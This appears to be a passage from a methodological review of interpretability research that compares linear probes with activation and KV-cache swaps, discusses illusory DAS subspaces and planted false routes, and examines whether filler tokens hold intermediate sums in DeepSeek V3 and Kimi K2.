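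Two further results weaken the contrast. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18 per cent, so the model clearly uses that direction.

Part of the problem is that alignment ignores activity. In a hypothetical example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0 adds nothing to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 10 adds 2. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using a method that accounts for activity, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 12.1 per cent for 16 shared features. The study is therefore better evidence against judging features by alignment alone than against probes in general.

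It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". The researchers think the features carry a signal for truth, but a bias towards the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

Xun (2026) found in *Lagged Coupling* that probes could read a target property almost perfectly from early in the training of Pythia language models. But pushing the models' internal states along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. The best direction for reading a property may not be the one that later layers respond to.

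Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, compared a partial swap with a full one. They asked chat models about imaginary worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, a probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the right answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time, but the models answered correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time. In one Qwen model, changing the state along a single readable direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Swapping in the whole state from a matched question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. The full swap shows little about the readable direction, though, because it was made late in the model, where the last token's state has mostly turned into an answer.

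### Four combinations of readable and used

A probe for a property X and a swap at the same token can give four combinations of results.

| Result | Example | What it suggests | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is readable, and the swap gives the predicted answer | The newline in Gemma-3-27B | The model probably uses X there, or something that varies with X | Whether the swap moved X itself, using donors that separate it from related information |
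| X is readable, but the swap has no effect | The newline in Qwen3-32B | The model ignores X there, or has another source for it | Other layers, joint swaps with other positions, and blocked attention |
| X isn't readable, but the swap gives the predicted answer | A patch with a shape in the middle layers | The probe missed X, or the model works X out from something else in the state | Other probes, other properties and more donors |
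| X isn't readable, and the swap has no effect | The first "number" in the tungsten question | The token probably doesn't carry X | Both methods at a token where they should succeed |

The probe and the swap must be at the same layer as well as the same token. In the counting model, for patches with shapes, the swap worked in the middle layers and the probe worked well only in the final ones. Someone who picked the best layer for each method would miss this difference and report that these patches are both readable and used.

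When X is readable from a token but swapping the token does nothing, the token may still be a backup source of X. In Qwen3-32B, swapping the newline at every layer rules out a badly chosen layer as the reason for the null result. But the second line can still get the original rhyme from the last word of the first line, which may outweigh anything the newline supplies. To test this, one could block the second line's attention to that word, then see whether the model still rhymes and whether the newline swap now has an effect.

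Blocking attention can also show which route the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models to close nested brackets in the right order in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about 1 point.

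If the swap works but the probe fails, the model may use a format that a linear probe misses, as *Use and usability* (2026) points out. The experimenter may also be probing for the wrong property. If the fourth dot holds the name "tungsten", a probe for the last digit of its atomic number, 74, may fail on new elements, while a probe for the name would succeed. Using several donors helps show what the state determines. If states from gold, silver and lead change the answer to 85, 53 and 88, the dot's state must contain enough for the model to get the first number, even if no probe can read it.

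Two negative results are convincing only if the methods could have detected a representation. Swapping the state at the last token of "tungsten" in an early layer should change the answer to 85, and if it doesn't, the code or the prompts are probably at fault. The experimenter should also report the smallest effect the test could have detected. Jacopin's newline experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines. If the answer changes on none of 20 independent prompts, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 prompts with no changed answers.

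## When a swap works for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. If inserting gold's state at the fourth dot changes the answer from 80 to 85, the model may still not normally take the first number from that dot. The swapped run has gold's state at one dot and tungsten's states everywhere else, which no prompt could produce. Later layers may respond to this mixture in a way that they never respond to ordinary text.

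### Two numbers that cancel out

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a small example. A state consists of four numbers, and the network chooses between two answers by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every real input, h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and the choice depends only on h₃ and h₄. For example, the target state could be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the donor state (3, 3, −1, −1).

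| Numbers taken from the donor | Resulting state | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ and h₄ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| All four | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |

Swapping h₂ alone gives the donor's answer only because the swap upsets a balance that holds on all real inputs. An experimenter might mistake this result for evidence that the network reads its answer from h₂. A control donor with the same answer as the target could reveal the mistake. For example, if another real input gives (5, 5, 1, 1), inserting its h₂ gives y = −3 and changes the answer.

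Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example shows what can go wrong with a swap at one token. If h₁ were at the fourth dot and h₂ at the fifth, replacing the fourth dot's whole state would break the cancellation in the same way. The inserted state would come from a real prompt, but no real prompt would produce the resulting combination of states across the dots.

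### Swapping one direction

The risk is greater when the experimenter swaps only part of a state. There is a good reason to do so, since a dot's whole state carries much more than one number. The usual method picks a direction v of length 1 and changes the state only along it:

new state = target state + (v · donor state − v · target state) × v

To find v, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the answers the hypothesis predicts. The search optimises only for those answers, so it can return any direction that produces them.

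Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

hidden state = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

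Now let the target input be 74 and the donor input 79, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The donor's state is further along this direction because its h₁ is larger. The swap spreads the difference over both h₁ and h₂, which changes the hidden state from (74, 0, 74) to (76.5, 2.5, 74). The output is then 2 × 2.5 + 74 = 79, which matches the donor's output even though h₃ is still 74. The swap used the variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, which is normally off.

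This can happen in the feed-forward blocks of real models. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 numbers at a position and then reduces them to 768 with a linear map, so changing the 3,072 numbers along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the sentences about Mary and John, in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who isn't repeated. Some attention heads pass on a signal about whether to copy the first name or the second. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal at the last token, once inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then swapped the value along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make the model choose the wrong name. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced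 the right name's lead. A value above 100 means the wrong name was ahead on average.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole state | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. No part of that state is strictly disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that the name-copying heads don't read. In the feed-forward block, swapping along the direction cut the lead by almost half, but most of the effect came from the direction's disconnected part, and swapping the whole block slightly helped the right name. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction is not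 evidence that the trained block handles names.

They expect the same problem in most feed-forward blocks between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers have computed at a position has to pass through it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that the pattern will be common but don't consider it an illusion. They think that real inputs make states vary along many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and that a good description of a representation may include those directions.

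They also object to the check that removes the disconnected part. When they apply it to h₃ in the small network, which does carry the input, the swap keeps only a fifth of its effect and gives 75 instead of 79, so the check seems to reject the correct answer. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as they say the original code did, both h₃ and the misleading direction pass. We therefore can't use the small network to judge the check.

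Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from real models is stronger. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that closes nearly half of the lead matters. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the donor's answer for that pair. They recommend fitting on many examples and testing on others.

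The two groups agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream at the last token gave the predicted name about 70 per cent of the time, while the direction in the feed-forward block did so 4 per cent of the time. The rate was close to zero at earlier tokens. The groups disagree mostly about how to describe a direction that works only under intervention. Makelov and colleagues seem right to discount such a direction as evidence of what the model does on ordinary text, especially given the result with random weights.

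### Unnatural states are common but often harmless

Grant and colleagues looked at how often interventions create states unlike those from real text. They tested adding an average difference between two kinds of prompt, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

A partial swap can combine two natural states into an unnatural one. Suppose that natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem.

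An unnatural state does no harm if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. If the next weight matrix W turns the extra part e into zero, then

W(h + e) = Wh + We = Wh

and the computation continues as before. In the small copying network, raising h₁ from 74 to 76.5 is harmless in this sense. Raising h₂ from 0 to 2.5 is not, because it opens a route that real inputs never use.

An unusual route is acceptable if the experimenter claims only that a direction can control the model's answer, but not if the claim is that the model normally takes 74 from the fourth dot. Grant and colleagues also show that an unusual state can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so the experimenter should test several contexts.

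As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty to DAS that keeps altered states close to natural states with the same content. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the states more natural without reducing the success rate. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful differences from natural states from harmless ones, and the paper gives no general method for telling them apart.

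### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the search can use more flexible maps. Such a map converts a state into a new set of numbers. The experimenter swaps some of them, then uses the map's inverse to convert the result back into a state.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is some map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables that makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof assumes that the network solves the task and has enough units to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that there are only countably many inputs, which is true of text, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that for any output, each layer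 has some state that produces it. So a perfect match between swaps and predictions is evidence for the algorithm only if the experimenter has restricted the map.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, and finding it could require complete knowledge of the network. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for Pythia language models on sentences like those about Mary and John, and tested them on held-out examples. Swaps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time even in models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the success must have come from the map. Straight directions came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

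A flexible map can supply the answer itself, as a probe does when it memorises atomic numbers. Experimenters who use DAS or anything more flexible should therefore repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model.

### Planting false routes to see who finds them

In a normal model, nobody knows which successful swaps worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding false routes themselves. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" in one task, and make a verb agree with its subject in the other.

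Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input to a later feed-forward block. Its threshold is slightly above the highest value that any test prompt reaches, so the unit stays off for all of them and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes the value past the threshold switches the unit on. The researchers could then disable the planted units and repeat the intervention. If it had given the predicted answer before but failed without the planted units, the original success was false.

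They first checked whether false successes had more unusual states at the intervention site. On the pronoun task, two measures of distance from natural states had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. False successes were often closer to natural states than genuine ones were, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a planted route. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much states normally vary in each direction, was inconsistent, with AUCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two tasks. *reward-lens* uses this measure to flag unreliable patches, so its flags warrant some caution.

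Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. For each feed-forward neuron in the later layers, they record the range of values in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and calculate

reliance on unusual activity = (lead before forcing − lead after forcing) / typical lead

where the lead is the winning answer's advantage in logits, and a negative result counts as zero. With invented numbers, if the lead falls from 4 to 0.5 and a typical lead is 3.5, the reliance is 1. Unusual activity then supplied as much of the lead as a normal prompt would provide in total.

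Some planted routes drove individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Others spread a signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so only the combination was unnatural. The table gives the AUC for detecting false successes, over both tasks and all four models.

| Test | Neurons outside their ranges | Only the combination unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural states (first two measures) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
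| Forcing each neuron into its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also forcing natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The test scores well in the first column partly because it checks for exactly what those routes do. It often fails in the second column, which is more informative. Forcing the neurons into combinations seen in similar natural runs helped in the larger models, except on the pronoun task in Qwen. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a false route through attention or a later dot.

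The result for DAS is more worrying. When the researchers ran it on models with planted routes of the first kind, those routes supplied more than half of the winning lead in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task. That share fell to 6 to 25 per cent for routes that kept every neuron within its range. On verb agreement in GPT-2 it was at most 7 per cent, probably because the model's own signal for that task was strong. So DAS readily ends up on a false route when that route is easier to use than the real one.

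On the pronoun task in GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successful swaps that depended on the planted routes from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, with a modest loss of successes. The penalty worked much less well when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS then found fewer successful swaps, but at least 92 per cent of them still depended on the planted routes.

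### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted routes show how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, but not how often this happens, so Liu and Chen also ran the test on the same four models without them. They counted a success as suspect if its reliance on unusual activity was above 1. In every model and task, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from ordinary interventions were suspect, and none from swaps of whole states were.

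The exception was a restricted version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers barred it from the direction that ordinary DAS had found and from either the single direction or the four directions along which states vary most. On verb agreement, about 30 per cent of successes were suspect in both cases (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these came from swaps at the last token, where whole-state swaps gave no suspect cases. In Pythia-6.9B, the same search with one direction barred had 2,232 successes over three tasks, none of them suspect.

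The Qwen cases may not be false successes, since nobody knows the true route, and forcing neurons into their ranges can itself disturb later layers. The test can also miss false successes. In the models with planted routes, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of them when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination was unusual. False routes of this second kind could therefore be common in ordinary models and go undetected.

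### Choosing and checking a swap

For a claim about one token, the safest starting point is to swap in the token's whole state from a natural matched prompt. That state doesn't come from a search, so it hasn't been optimised to produce the answer. If the experimenter needs to isolate 74 from everything else at the fourth dot, they can look for a direction in the residual stream and compare its effect with that of the whole-state swap. A direction that works where the whole state does nothing is suspect, as in GPT-2's feed-forward block. They should also avoid applying the swap at more than its natural strength. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had found before they planted any routes, and applied them at up to four times the natural strength. On the pronoun task, the planted routes that pushed neurons out of range then dominated 31 to 77 per cent of the successes.

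Any direction needs testing on prompts that weren't used to find it. For element sums, this means new elements as well as new wording. Testing on new prompts can reveal overfitting but not a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction still worked on new names, places and sentence templates.

To look for a dormant route, the experimenter can compare later activity in the swapped run with natural runs that also lead to 85, such as gold plus carbon, platinum plus nitrogen (78 + 7) and iridium plus oxygen (77 + 8). The comparison should cover the later dots and the colon in "Answer:", because the inserted state can affect all of them. If holding the neurons within their natural ranges returns the answer to 80, the swap is poor evidence that the model normally reads the number from the fourth dot.

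Swapping all ten dots together is a useful second test, because they then come from a single prompt and no longer conflict with one another. The run as a whole is still unnatural, since the question names tungsten. If the fourth dot's state gives 85 only when the other nine still come from the tungsten run, the conflict between the dots is probably producing the answer.

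## A complete case: two numbers held at filler tokens

The tungsten question comes from a study by Brauer and colleagues that applies several of these methods to a single case. They began with an overall gain in accuracy and ended with a claim about which filler positions hold the first number. They used two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion).

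In the main task, two-fact addition, the model has to add two atomic numbers. Each prompt has five solved examples, then the question, a line with the label "Filler:" and the dots, and finally "Answer:". In one-fact addition, the model has to compute something like the atomic number of silicon plus 62. In the other tasks, it has to give a letter in the name of a city or element, or solve a small system of equations by computing every value from numbers in the prompt.

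### The gain in accuracy

With 50 filler dots, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on 1,500 two-fact sums rose from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. It rose much more on the other tasks, from 54 to about 72 per cent on one-fact addition with 100 or more filler items, and from 31.1 to 61.0 per cent on the systems of equations. Kimi K2's accuracy on two-fact sums rose from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent when the filler was a count to 50.

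Unfortunately, the task with the best evidence about positions has the smallest gain, three percentage points, or a net 45 questions. An unpaired test on the two accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.05. A paired test would probably be more decisive. The paper reports one for counting filler, where 135 sums went from wrong to right and the p-value was about 0.0005, which implies that roughly 80 went from right to wrong. We can't apply those figures to the dots, which may have changed a different number of answers.

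Filler before the question produced no gain, so a general benefit from extra text is unlikely. The system prompt could also explain the improvement, because it told the model how many filler tokens to expect and therefore changed with the filler. Greenblatt's test on Opus 4.5 suggests that this matters little, since such an announcement had almost no effect by itself. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that the added text improved the answers.

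### A route through the dots

At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, most of the attention that the answer position had given to the question went to the ten dots instead. Brauer and colleagues also found that the dots gave 5 to 12 per cent of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and that at layer 40 the later dots gave 19 to 23 per cent of theirs to earlier dots. Information could therefore travel from the question to the dots, from earlier dots to later ones, and then to the answer.

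These are averages over 100 one-fact prompts per condition, so applying them to two-fact sums is an extrapolation. They also don't show what information is passed on, which might be only the names of the elements. This evidence shows that the dots could supply a number, but it doesn't establish that they hold one.

### Where the numbers are readable

Next, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, kept only the numbers in the resulting list of words, and counted how often the top number was the right one. For the 244 sums (out of 1,000) that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, the best readings were:

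| Value | Most readable at | Layer | Examples where it is the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | The "Filler:" label | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

In the wider map, the first number appears early in the filler, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Kimi K2 shows the same general pattern. Without filler, the sum is still readable at the answer position, but the two numbers are fainter and not clearly separated.

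The best position for the first number is the label, not a dot. The label comes after the question and is the same in every prompt, so it can store a number as well as a dot can. 74 is probably easier to read at the label than at the fourth dot a few tokens later, and anyone who claims that the fourth dot carries 74 has to account for that.

A Jacobian lens picked out the same three positions and layers as the original lens, with accuracies within 2 points. Changing the precision of the model's weights affected the readings more. The researchers had used a publicly available version with weights compressed to 4 bits each to fit their hardware, and they repeated the analysis on the official 8-bit version. The peaks for the first number and the sum stayed in place, but the peak for the second number moved four positions later, a large shift in a row of ten dots. Two people who asked which dot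 holds carbon's 6 could therefore get different answers because one used a version with more coarsely rounded weights.

When the models answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the correct sum almost never was. Pooled over the filler tokens, the sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7 per cent of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2.0 per cent of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11.2 and 0.7 per cent. Brauer and colleagues conclude that in these cases the models retrieve both facts but fail to add them.

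That may be right, but the missing sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because near the end of the computation a lens tends to show what the model is about to output, which for a wrong answer isn't the right sum. It would help to search the same positions for the model's own wrong answer. If the model outputs 83 and 83 is readable at the last few dots, then it did compute a sum there and got it wrong. The failure can also happen earlier. On questions about capital cities, the city was less readable when DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly (47.9 per cent) than when it answered correctly (58.3 per cent), so in some cases the model probably never retrieved it.

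These readings support the claim that the numbers can be decoded at several filler positions in many examples. They don't show that the model uses the information at those positions.

### Transplanting the filler's cache

To test whether the model uses the numbers held at the filler tokens, the researchers ran a donor prompt and a target prompt separately. They then replaced the target's KV cache entries at the filler positions with the donor's, at every layer. They left the target's entries for the question unchanged and let the model predict the next token.

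The splice happens after both prompts have gone through the model, so any dot that keeps its own entries also keeps everything it had read from its neighbours. A partial transplant therefore tests what the answer position reads directly from the replaced dots, and misses anything that would normally reach the answer through a later dot.

The first transplants used 500 pairs of one-fact questions that added the same number to different facts, such as tungsten plus 30 (104) and gold plus 30 (109). With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 (95 per cent interval 81 to 108) to rank 11 (8 to 13) among the target's possible next tokens. It became the output in 13 per cent of all pairs, and in 22 per cent of pairs where the donor run had been right and the target run wrong.

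The 13 per cent figure is better evidence than the ranks. If a transplant left the model unsure which number to give, many numbers would rise in the ranking, including the donor's answer. An answer of exactly 109 is much less likely to arise by accident. The study compares each transplant with the unmodified run, and a comparison with donors from unrelated questions would show how much of the rise is specific to the donor.

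In a question about gold, the dots might carry only the name, and the model might do the lookup later. This explanation doesn't apply to the systems of equations, which have no name to look up. For these, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to 15 over 409 pairs. But most of the answers that changed were wrong, and the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4 per cent of pairs.

So the answer depends on the filler states as a group, and on content that differs between donor and target. This does not quite show that the gain in accuracy depends on that content. A more direct test would be to replace the filler's cache with an average over many questions and check whether accuracy falls back to its level without filler.

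### Twelve positions against forty-one

The transplants described so far replaced the whole filler region. The paper's most important experiment used two-fact sums with 50 dots and replaced only parts of the region. The region has 53 positions, so it presumably includes the label as well as the dots.

Brauer and colleagues first used the lens to find the positions where each number is readable. They counted a number as readable at a position if, at one or more layers, it ranked first in the lens output in more than 15 per cent of correctly answered examples. The first number was readable at twelve positions and the second at sixteen, and a position could count for both.

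They then built 405 pairs with the same second element and different first elements, such as tungsten plus carbon and gold plus carbon, keeping only pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly. In another 436 pairs, the second element differed instead. The table shows how many ranks the donor's answer rose, with 95 per cent intervals, and how often it became the output.

| Number that differs | Positions replaced | Ranks climbed | Donor's answer given |
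|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 (61–85) | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it is readable | 65 (54–76) | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 (9–16) | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 (44–73) | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it is readable | 49 (38–63) | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 (9–16) | 0.2% |

This result is strong because replacing the 41 positions had less than a fifth of the effect of replacing the 12. If disturbance alone pushed the donor's answer up the list, we'd expect the larger set to have more effect. The researchers also chose the 12 positions by reading them rather than by trying transplants, so the two methods could easily have given conflicting results.

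It is still a result about a group. Stricter thresholds of 20 and 30 per cent left fewer positions and weakened the effect, which the researchers take as a sign that each number is spread over several places. They didn't transplant single positions. (When Baherwani and colleagues tried that on a different task and model, it recovered nothing.)

The group is also defined by averages. A position can pass the 15 per cent threshold even if, at its best layer, the number comes top in fewer than a fifth of the examples. So a dot can be one of the 12 without having held 74 in the run about tungsten and carbon.

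The low rate of full swaps matters more than the ranks suggest. Replacing the 12 positions produced the donor's answer in about 18 of the 405 pairs. In the rest, the model kept its own answer or gave a third number. The paper notes that on sums with two retrieved numbers, a transplant disturbs the calculation more often than it cleanly replaces a number. The target's question is still in the cache and may pull the model back towards tungsten, or dots from two different runs may not fit together well.

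Finally, these pairs can't show that the 12 positions carry the number 79. The donor and target share the second element, so the answer would be the same whether the positions carried "gold", 79 or the finished sum 85. The element names are certainly present. In one of the paper's lists of decoded tokens, for a sum of boron (5) and neptunium (93), the top entry is the Chinese character for boron, although the question was in English. It scores several times higher than either number.

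### Decoding without the answer key

Reading the lens maps requires knowing which number to look for. Brauer and colleagues also tested whether someone who didn't know the hidden numbers could recover them. For each example, they took the lens readings at every filler position in the second half of the layers and subtracted the average reading over all examples, which removes tokens that always appear. They summed the results and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, the judge, which had to guess the numbers.

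When DeepSeek V3 answered two-fact sums correctly, the two numbers being added were the top two numbers in the list 35.2 per cent of the time. Recovery rose to 82.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For Kimi K2, the figures were 74.1 and 90.0 per cent.

A judge that knows some chemistry could be supplying the numbers itself, so the researchers ran three controls. When they gave the judge another example's list, its success on two-fact sums fell to about zero. When they removed everything except numbers, it fell to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3, about the same as without a judge. When they replaced the two correct numbers with random ones but left the names in place, it fell to 39.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2 per cent for Kimi K2.

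The researchers conclude that the judge chooses among candidates in the list. That seems true of most cases, but 39.2 per cent is a lot of correct guesses from lists without the correct numbers. In those cases the judge presumably saw something like "boron" and supplied the 5. The 82.3 per cent therefore measures what a knowledgeable reader can work out from the filler, sometimes from names rather than numbers.

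The systems of equations are a cleaner test because they give a judge nothing to infer from, and the judges added almost nothing there. The intermediate value was among the top five numbers in 94.8 per cent of examples, while the value it was calculated from, which appears in the prompt, was among them in only 21.9 per cent. If the filler only echoed the prompt, we'd expect the value from the prompt to appear more often.

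Since this procedure adds up all the positions, it can't support a claim about any one of them. The paper acknowledges other limits too. The researchers chose tasks whose hidden values are single, nameable things, and nobody had trained the models to hide anything. A lens also can't detect computation that never appears as vocabulary. The transplants, which provide the evidence for the causal claims, used only the compressed DeepSeek V3.

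### Testing a single dot

A stronger claim is that the fourth of ten dots supplies the first number. Testing it requires new donors, transplants at one position at a time, and a way to find out what the other dots contribute. Ten dots are better than 50 because fewer positions could hold copies of the number.

The study's elements make about 8,000 ordered sums, of which DeepSeek V3 would get perhaps 1,900 right. An experimenter could split the elements in half, use one half to choose the dot and the other to test it, and still have over 400 correctly answered sums for the test. The five solved examples should not contain any donor's element or number, since the model might pick it up from there.

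The donors should give different answers depending on what the dot carries. For a target run about tungsten plus carbon, whose normal answer is 80, the predictions are:

| Donor question | If the dot supplies the first number | If it supplies the element's name | If it supplies the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold plus carbon | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Gold plus oxygen | 85 | 85 | 87 |
| Three times 23, plus oxygen | 75 | No element to look up | 77 |
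| Tungsten plus oxygen | 80 | 80 | 82 |

The gold and carbon donor, the kind the study used, can't separate the three possibilities, but the third donor can. It is designed so that the model must work out 69 instead of copying it from the prompt, because DeepSeek V3 seldom seems to keep given values at the filler. The experimenter should first check that 69 is readable at the fourth dot of the donor run. If it isn't, an unchanged answer would mean very little.

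The third donor's question may also have a different number of tokens, which would put its fourth dot at a different position in the sequence. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) moves cached text to new positions by rotating the keys to match and leaving the values unchanged. Padding the shorter prompt before the question is simpler if the padding doesn't affect the answers.

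Each transplant should replace the fourth dot's keys and values at every layer. The experimenter should run it once with the later dots unchanged and once with them recomputed, to separate the fourth dot's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later dots. The experimenter should then do the same at the other nine dots and at the label, which is the strongest alternative candidate. The transplant should not include "Answer:", because changing even one token's cache can matter. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which moves caches between a base model and fine-tuned versions of it, found that adding only the last token of the prompt could change behaviour substantially.

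Some controls should leave the output exactly as it was. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, put a position's own entries back and, separately, swapped the entries at the preceding position, which was identical in both runs. Neither changed the output. Here the first "number" in the question would serve as the identical position, at least for donors that share the wording up to that point. Transplanting random sets of 12 would also be a useful control for the group of 12. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that its chosen tokens had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of the same number of random tokens.

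A single token that clearly affects the answer may still not supply a value. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four variables with their values, followed by a line such as "a = b + 1". They replaced the cache for that line with the cache from a prompt that had the same values but the line "a = c + 1". The model's answer changed to c plus 1 in 64 per cent of cases. Hiding the line that gave c's value removed the effect, which shows that the model was using the transplanted tokens to find c's value in that line.

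The "b" token in "b + 1" also carried b's value. Wu and Shomali trained a small add-on to answer from the operation line alone, and it could often recover the value from that token's cache alone, mostly at layers 12 to 15. The unmodified model rarely answered from that cache. A dot could likewise contain 74 but serve mainly to direct attention elsewhere.

Swapping keys and values separately would help to tell these apart, since keys guide attention and values supply content. *SCIT* (2026) does this with models trained to reason in internal states instead of words. In small models doing arithmetic, the effect came from swapping the values or the full entries at the last reasoning steps, while in several larger ones it came from swapping the prompt's entries or the whole cache.

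To find out whether the other dots could replace the fourth, the experimenter should also transplant all of gold's filler except the fourth dot into the tungsten run. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar check on models that report whether an answer came from a document or from memory. Transplanting the full cache for the question and answer flipped every report. Restoring a small part of the original cache cut the flip rate to 1.1 per cent in one model and zero in another, whereas restoring a comparable part as a control left nearly all the flips in place.

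The two directions can give very different results. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. One head added 2.58 to the right answer's lead when they restored it in a corrupted run, but removing it from a normal run cost only 0.29. For the dot, let Y be the logit of 85 minus the logit of 80. Then

interaction = Y(all of gold's filler) − Y(only the fourth dot) − Y(all but the fourth dot) + Y(none)

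With invented values of 3, −3.5, 1 and −4, gold's fourth dot adds 0.5 by itself and 2 when the rest of the filler already comes from gold. The interaction is the difference, 1.5. A negative interaction would suggest that the fourth dot and the rest of the filler carry copies of the same information, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that different relationships can produce the same sign.

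Full swaps will probably be too rare to be the main measure. If one dot produced the donor's answer in 1 of 200 pairs, about 600 pairs would be needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. The logit of the predicted answer is a more sensitive measure, and it needs the usual checks against neighbouring numbers and unrelated donors. The intervals should again come from resampling elements.

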